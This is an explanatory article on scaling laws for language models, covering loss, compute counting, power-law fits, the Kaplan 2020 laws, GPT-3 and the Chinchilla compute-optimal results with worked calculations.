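# Scaling laws: forecasting the results of training large AI models

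## What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives an AI model's prediction error as a function of the model's size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. The error falls predictably as these grow. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit these formulas to small, cheap training runs and then extend the curve to runs that cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks scaling laws among the most important empirical findings in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large networks of adjustable numbers. Using scaling laws takes care, beginning with the definition of "error".

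### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

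The loss measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. Each token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, the model starts with "I", and it gives these invented probabilities to the words that come next.

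| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The three numbers add up to 8.52, so the loss is 8.52 / 3 = 2.84. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, the loss would have been 2.61. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a correct token given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total. Before a model has learned anything, its loss is close to that of blind guessing. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

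Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the chocolate example it is about 17, so the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 17 tokens.

Losses for leading commercial models were mostly secret until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published some. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.91, and one that always gave it 47% would have a loss of 0.76.

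These numbers are far below 2.84 partly because the test text was computer code, which is more repetitive than prose. The text was held out, meaning OpenAI had kept it out of the training data so that the models could not do well by memorising it. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare, as thezvi (2026) objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because they depend on both the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer cuts the same sentence into fewer, longer pieces, the model makes fewer guesses but each one is harder, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse.

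### Counting the compute

Compute, in this field, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, a good estimate of the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The six is the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. It starts at the output and moves back through the network's layers, multiplying and adding twice for each parameter, once to carry the error signal to the previous layer and once to compute the correction for the parameter itself. These four operations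 bring the total to six.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its compute was therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

A machine that performed 10^15 operations per second would need ten years to do this, so developers spread a training run over thousands of chips.

The estimate leaves out the computation a language model does to compare each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, this adds about 5% for a 48-layer model with layers 1,600 numbers wide that reads 1,024 tokens at a time. The share is larger for models that read very long documents. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for them N has to count only the parameters in use.

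### The power law and its floor

A power law is a relationship of the form y = k·x^(−b), where k and b are constants. The minus sign is there because loss goes down as scale goes up. The constant b, called the exponent, sets how fast y falls. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^(−b), whether x starts large or small. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, for example, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

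Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log k − b·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. So if a researcher plots the results on axes where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equal distances apart, points that follow a power law lie on a straight line, and a ruler is enough to extend it.

Loss cannot follow such a line for ever, because a pure power law heads towards zero and text is never fully predictable. Suppose that half of all people who write "I really like" go on to write "chocolate" and the other half write "tea". The best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its loss on that token is still 0.69. Averaged over a whole body of text, this unavoidable part is the irreducible loss, E. Adding it to the power law gives the usual form of a scaling law:

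L = E + k·C^(−b).

The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The table below uses E = 1.7, b = 0.155 and a value of k that makes the reducible loss 1 at 10^20 FLOP. These constants are made up, but their sizes are realistic for a language model.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 10^21 | 0.70 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
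| 10^22 | 0.49 | 2.19 | 0.21 |
| 10^23 | 0.34 | 2.04 | 0.15 |
| 10^24 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.10 |
| 10^25 | 0.17 | 1.87 | 0.07 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. Since less is left each time, the absolute gain shrinks. The last step in the table takes 10,000 times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by less than a quarter as much. A small reduction can still be valuable. GPT-4 and the OpenAI model at 0.76 differ by only 0.15, and the latter, according to overfeed.news, produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

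With a floor in the formula, the loss curves on logarithmic axes and flattens out towards E. Only the reducible loss, L − E, follows a straight line. Nobody can measure E directly for real text, so researchers estimate it from the same runs as k and b. Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formulas but noted that the trend would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

A developer can use the finished formula to predict the loss from a given amount of compute, or to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss. With GPT-3's compute, the made-up formula above gives a loss of about 1.99. Rearranged as C = (k/(L − E))^(1/b), it gives about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a loss of 1.90, roughly ten times GPT-3's compute. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes the main use of scaling laws as reducing the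 risk of an expensive training run by predicting its result from cheaper ones.

But a developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how large to make the model and how much text to collect, and a formula in C alone doesn't help with that. The compute that trained GPT-3 could also have trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text. To choose between the two, the developer needs a formula that includes N and D separately.

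### From learning curves to a joint formula

Researchers worked out the effect of data first, long before large language models. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a database of 60,000 handwritten digits and a new network that needed three weeks to train on all of them. They wanted to know in advance whether the full training run would be worthwhile. *Learning Curves* points out that a single small trial can mislead, because the curves of two networks can cross. In one of its diagrams, the classifier that is best with 10,000 examples falls behind once there are more than 15,000.

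They therefore measured the error at several training-set sizes and fitted a curve. In the notation used here, they assumed that error on new examples falls towards a value E as E + k·D^(−b), while error on the training examples rises towards the same value as E − k·D^(−b). The sum of the two errors is then 2E, and their difference is 2k·D^(−b), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and gives k and b. From three measurements of the new network, they forecast that training it on all 60,000 digits would reduce its error to less than half that of the group's older network, LeNet. They then did the training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

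Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tried the same idea on a much larger scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks. For each task, they cut the training data into random portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before, looked for the best model for each portion, and tested all the models on the same held-out examples.

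Hestness and colleagues found that error followed a power law in all four areas. The exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theoretical work had predicted. Halving the error takes four times the data with an exponent of 0.5, about seven times with 0.35, and about 20,000 times with 0.07. The researchers also found that a better network design moved the whole line down without making it steeper.

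The power law covered only the middle of the curve. Models did little better than guessing when they had very little data, and Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at the irreducible error once there was enough. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* reports the same three stages for data, parameters and compute, across a wide range of networks and tasks.

The translation experiments turned up another kind of floor. When Hestness and colleagues kept the translation model at one size and gave it more and more data, its error levelled off early, because the model had run out of capacity. A larger model would have gone on improving. So the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, and Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both into one formula. Its core, again in the notation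 used here, is

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

The middle term is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the last is the cost of limited data. If the middle term stands at 0.1 and the last at 0.2, then even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.1, and the developer would do better to look for more data. (The full version has an extra piece for the guessing stage at the start of the curve.)

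Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. In the most demanding test, they fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and then predicted the error of the larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. These models were small by later standards. The largest language model had 41 million parameters, and GPT-3 has over 4,000 times as many.

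Rosenfeld and colleagues said that their formula was a good approximation and might not be the true relationship. The same is true of all scaling laws. The constants in a scaling law are specific to one way of training one kind of model on one kind of data, unlike the constants in a law of physics, which hold everywhere. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of their constants depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

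In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers, 45 of which used a power law, and warned that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. Phillip Isola said in a 2024 MIT lecture on scaling laws that nobody yet knew whether the results would last. Extending a line from small runs to one a thousand times larger assumes that nothing important changes in between, and the small runs alone cannot confirm that assumption.

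## How the first laws were measured, from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Between February 2019 and May 2020, OpenAI went from observing that larger language models did better to building one based on a fitted curve. It trained GPT-2 in four sizes, fitted scaling laws to models no larger than GPT-2, and then trained GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had over ten times the parameters and was trained on over ten times the data. Both are transformers, the network design behind most large language models, in which every layer combines information from earlier tokens. GPT-2's training text, WebText, came from 8 million web pages. OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as a rough sign that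 somebody had found them worth reading.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four versions of GPT-2 and tested them on standard collections of text without further training. The table gives three of their results. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Lower perplexity is better.

| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA, correct | Penn Treebank, perplexity | WikiText-103, perplexity |
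|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 46.0% | 65.9 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 24 | 55.5% | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 36 | 60.1% | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 63.2% | 35.8 | 17.5 |

Nine of the ten reported measures improved with each increase in model size. The exception was a test of choosing missing nouns in children's books, where the two largest models scored about the same.

The largest model was still underfitting, meaning it had not captured all the regularities in its training text. Its loss on WebText pages it had trained on was close to its loss on pages it had never seen, and both fell as model size increased. A model that was memorising would have had a much lower loss on the pages it had trained on. The loss on unseen pages was also still falling when training stopped, so either a larger model or a longer run could have lowered it further.

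Radford and colleagues thought their results resembled the trends that Hestness and colleagues had found at Baidu, and that these trends continued past a billion parameters. But they didn't fit a formula, and with four models trained on one dataset, they could not separate the effect of size from that of data or compute. OpenAI hypothesized that more compute and data would bring further gains.

### The 2020 experiment

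Kaplan and colleagues published their measurements eleven months later. They used WebText2, a larger version of the same text, with 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. They kept 660 million of those tokens for testing.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. It also varied the shape of the network, the length of text the model took in at once, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Most other settings stayed the same. A standard run made 250,000 adjustments with a batch of about 524,000 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the dataset. Two runs that differed only in their random starting values typically differed by about 0.02 in final loss.

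The count of 768 parameters for a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens leaves out the embeddings, a table that holds a list of numbers for each token. In a small model, this table has more parameters than the rest of the network. A network with two layers, each 128 numbers wide, has about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million inside it. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out because models of different depths then fell on one line when loss was plotted against size. With the table included, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced much of the error in the study's advice to the omission of embeddings.

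A network's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3% of the loss of a network with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers, each 1,600 wide. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions were far from the trend. A scaling law can therefore describe a model by one number, N, instead of a long list of design choices.

The type of network did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they were worse at predicting later ones, so the laws apply to transformers rather than to neural networks in general.

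The researchers also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. Loss was higher on this unfamiliar text, but it fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2 as the models grew. The gains therefore extended beyond the kind of pages in WebText2, which were chosen because Reddit users liked them.

### Three laws

To measure the effect of one quantity, Kaplan and colleagues made sure that the others were not holding the model back. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they took one model of about 700 million parameters, trained it on portions of the dataset and stopped each run when the test loss no longer improved. For compute, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size had reached with a given amount. The three fits were

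L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050.

Here C is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.74 for one a tenth that size.

The raw results gave the compute law an exponent of 0.057, but most of the runs used the same batch size, and a batch that suits a large model wastes compute on a small one. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed without this waste. This correction reduced the compute figures most for the small runs, which made the line less steep, and they recommended the corrected exponent of 0.050 for forecasts.

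| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

### What ten times the compute buys

The last row follows from two calculations. Multiplying compute by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), which is 0.891, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss requires multiplying compute by a factor x, where x^(−0.050) = 1/2, so x = 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or 1,048,576.

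A 1% reduction in loss takes 22% more compute, but percentages of loss understate how much the predictions improve. If a model's loss falls 11% from 3.0, its perplexity falls from 20 to about 14.5. If its loss halves, its perplexity falls to 4.5.

A small error in the exponent also greatly changes the millionfold figure. With the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

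Two later fits to results from the AI company DeepMind put the compute exponent at 0.155 and 0.178, about three times the value Kaplan and colleagues found. Most of this gap arises because the later exponents describe only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, while Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor and fitted one exponent to the whole loss.

To check this, Pearce and Song used the later formulas to generate losses for 20 imaginary models covering the range of sizes in the 2020 study. They left out the embeddings and fitted a power law without a floor. The exponents were 0.066 and 0.069, close to the raw 0.057. Over that range, a curve approaching a floor can easily be mistaken for a straight line.

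### Model size and data together

Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

Fitting the formula to runs that varied both the number of parameters and the amount of data gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The formula reduces to a law for parameters alone when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to a law for data alone when model size is unlimited. The fit was good except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 updates to the model.

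Rosenfeld and colleagues had added a term for model size to a term for data, so in their formula removing nine-tenths of the data raises the loss by the same amount for every model. In the newer formula the increase depends on model size, as its predictions for four cases show.

| Parameters | Loss with 2.2 billion tokens | Loss with 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| 1 billion | 2.62 | 2.37 |

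The extra text barely helps the small model but lowers the large one's loss by 0.25. By the same formula, making a model eight times larger requires about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

Most later work went back to the plain sum, but recent evidence favours the idea behind the bracket. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in a published set of 404 training runs that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They proposed a formula with a bracket raised to a fitted power, plus a floor. On 134 runs of their own, the formula cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the published set, it cut the error only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

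### The advice: a larger model, stopped early

Neither the joint formula nor the three laws describes a model partway through its training. For that, Kaplan and colleagues fitted one more equation, in which S is the number of times training adjusts the parameters:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if it trained for as long as it kept improving. The second is the extra loss from stopping sooner. Its exponent is ten times as large as the first term's, so it shrinks quickly at first and is soon small.

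Suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger and so has to make 1% fewer adjustments. The first term falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%, so the change lowers the loss only if the second term is less than about a tenth of the first. The loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first. The best use of the budget is therefore to train a model so large that training has to stop while the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually have settled.

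Researchers at the time usually trained models for much longer than Kaplan and colleagues' recipe called for. Kaplan and colleagues compared their recipe with a run that continues until its loss is within 2% of the value it would eventually reach. Their recipe needed a model 2.7 times as large to reach the same loss, but it used 7.7 times fewer parameter updates and 65% less compute.

They then worked out how the best model size changes with the budget. It grew as

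N ∝ C^0.73,

which leaves D ∝ C^0.27 for the data, since compute is proportional to N × D. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 6.5.

Nearly all the extra data would go into larger batches, and the number of adjustments would barely grow. This was convenient for developers, because many chips can work on one batch at once, while adjustments have to be made one after another.

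Larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens and fewer parameter updates than small ones, which supports the advice to favor larger models over more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the laws it came from, because loss falls faster with data (an exponent of 0.095) than with parameters (0.076). But the data law describes models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving. It doesn't account for the compute used to process every token, including repeats.

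The optimum was also broad. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the optimal number of parameters would need only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. An error in the exponent relating optimal model size to compute is more serious, because the resulting error in size grows with every increase in the budget. Later work found that data should grow about as fast as the model.

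Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the lowest loss the data law allows falls more slowly than the loss the compute law predicts, so at some point the compute law predicts a loss lower than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7, and said that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They expected their laws to fail at that point or earlier. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

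### GPT-3 as a test

Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, already within a factor of three of the crossing. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) broadly followed the advice and trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. One of their smaller models, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million.

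OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. These sizes did not exactly follow Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which gives a best size of several hundred billion parameters for the compute used to train the largest model. The smallest model was less than a tenth of the size the formula recommends for its compute. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis that relied on the 2020 laws, described 300 billion tokens as more data than was efficient for these models.

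The final losses of the eight models therefore don't follow the compute law. Brown and colleagues instead plotted the loss of every model throughout its training, and added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The law describes the lower edge of these curves, which is the lowest loss any model had reached with a given amount of compute.

Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure" from the trend. With an exponent of 0.050, a hundredfold increase in compute should lower the loss by about 21%.

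This was impressive because GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2020 study. The training mix had also changed, with only 22% now coming from WebText2 and most of it from a filtered crawl of the web, and the models took in 2,048 tokens at once instead of 1,024. Performance also improved on text from other sources. On Penn Treebank, which is older than the modern web and so unlikely to be in the training data, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3.

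The test was limited, though, because only one model was near the far end of the line, and a slight departure from the line could also be the start of a bend towards the floor.

### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might conceal abrupt changes in what models can do. Brown and colleagues tested this on dozens of tasks. They mostly gave the model a few solved examples in its input, followed by a new problem, and did not adjust its parameters. (This is the "few-shot" method of their title.)

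The average score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. So did scores on some individual tests, such as TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions on which GPT-3 reached 71.2%, but arithmetic scores did not.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half correct | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94% |
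| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29% |

The results of the seven smaller models gave little reason to expect that the largest would score 94% on three-digit subtraction, and the loss curve showed no corresponding jump. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, so memorised answers do not explain the change. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. The scoring probably made the jump look sharper, because an answer with one wrong digit earned no credit.

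On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller models did no better than guessing. In one of the test's three rounds, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best existing system. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing, and rewording the question several ways did not help.

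The eight models almost never turned a reversed word such as "stcejbo" back into "objects", and GPT-3 succeeded less than 1% of the time. This may be partly because the tokenizer's tokens are usually several letters long, so a model has to work out how each one is spelled before it can reorder the letters.

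## Choosing model size and data for a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a developer who doubles the size of the model should also double the data. They had trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Researchers usually call this work the Chinchilla paper, after the model that DeepMind built to test it.

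### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways.

For the training-curve method, DeepMind trained models of between 70 million and 10 billion parameters. It trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and each run gave a curve of loss against compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers noted which run had the lowest loss, its model size and how many tokens it had processed by then. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the best model sizes lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.50, so N ∝ C^0.50. The best token counts gave the same slope.

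For the equal-compute method, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the smallest models are too small to make good use of their text and the largest are trained on too little of it. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size, and found that this size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. When they repeated the method on other datasets, the exponent was 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub.

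For the fitted-formula method they collected the final losses of all these runs and fitted the same kind of sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Given the five constants, the formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of data, including combinations nobody has trained. The prediction's accuracy depends on the formula and on how well the constants were fitted.

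| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth in parameters and tokens with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 and 3.2 times |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 and 1.9 times |

All three methods implied that the largest models of the day were far too big for their training data. The training-curve method implied that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and that a model with a trillion parameters would be the right choice only with a compute budget of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 400 times GPT-3's.

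### Deriving the optimum

The best split follows from the fitted formula with a little calculus. Compute fixes the number of tokens once the developer has chosen the model size, because C = 6ND means D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last one. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so

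−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and writing D back in gives

α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β).

On a fixed compute budget, a model that is 1% larger must be trained on 1% fewer tokens. This makes the size term about α% smaller and the data term about β% larger. At the optimum these two changes cancel, so if α and β are about equal, as they are for text, the two terms should be about equal too. If the data term is much larger than the size term, the model is too large for the budget.

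Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The matching number of tokens is D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)). The exponents for parameters and tokens add up to one, and each is a half when α equals β. If β is larger than α, the data term shrinks faster with more tokens than the parameter term does with more parameters, so more of the extra compute should go into parameters.

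### One budget and three sets of constants

DeepMind wanted to know the best model for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, its figure for the compute behind Gopher, a language model it had already built. For this budget C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these,

αA/βB = 138.2/115.0 = 1.20, so G = 1.20^(1/0.62) = 1.34,

N = 1.34 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4516 = 3.2 × 10^10.

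That is a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. This contradicts the training-curve method, which gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for the same budget. It also contradicts the paper's statement that the fitted formula gives 40 billion parameters.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's raw results, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had very few tokens for their model size and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

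| | Printed constants | Unrounded constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best parameters at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

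Rounding caused part of the problem. The more precise exponents appeared only as comments in the paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13%, because the formula raises a number of around 100 billion to this power. This makes the formula overestimate how much data to use.

The rest came from the fitting program, which adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the fit barely improves. DeepMind's version averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann's co-author Sebastian Borgeaud confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

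The same fault explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported too little uncertainty. They estimated it by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs, but the program barely moved from its starting point each time, so the middle 80% of the exponents for parameters lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the training-curve and equal-compute methods.

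The worked calculation with the refitted constants is

αA/βB = 167.6/762.9 = 0.220, so G = 0.220^(1/0.7136) = 0.120,

N = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 = 7.2 × 10^10.

The refitted formula also predicts whether GPT-3 or a model a tenth of its size trained on ten times as much text would have the lower loss. Each of the three rows below is for a model trained with GPT-3's compute, and the losses are for DeepMind's data and tokenizer.

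| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| 53 billion (optimum) | 990 billion | 0.090 | 0.085 | 1.99 |
| 17.5 billion | 3 trillion | 0.132 | 0.057 | 2.01 |

GPT-3 and the small model reach almost the same loss because GPT-3 is about as far above the optimal size as the small model is below it. A model with the best split between size and data would match GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute.

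### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size for the same compute, and their estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

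| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

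Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its score was above the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. On the Pile, a large collection of text from many kinds of source, Chinchilla predicted the text better than Gopher on all 19 parts for which DeepMind gave results. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on this result because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test text.

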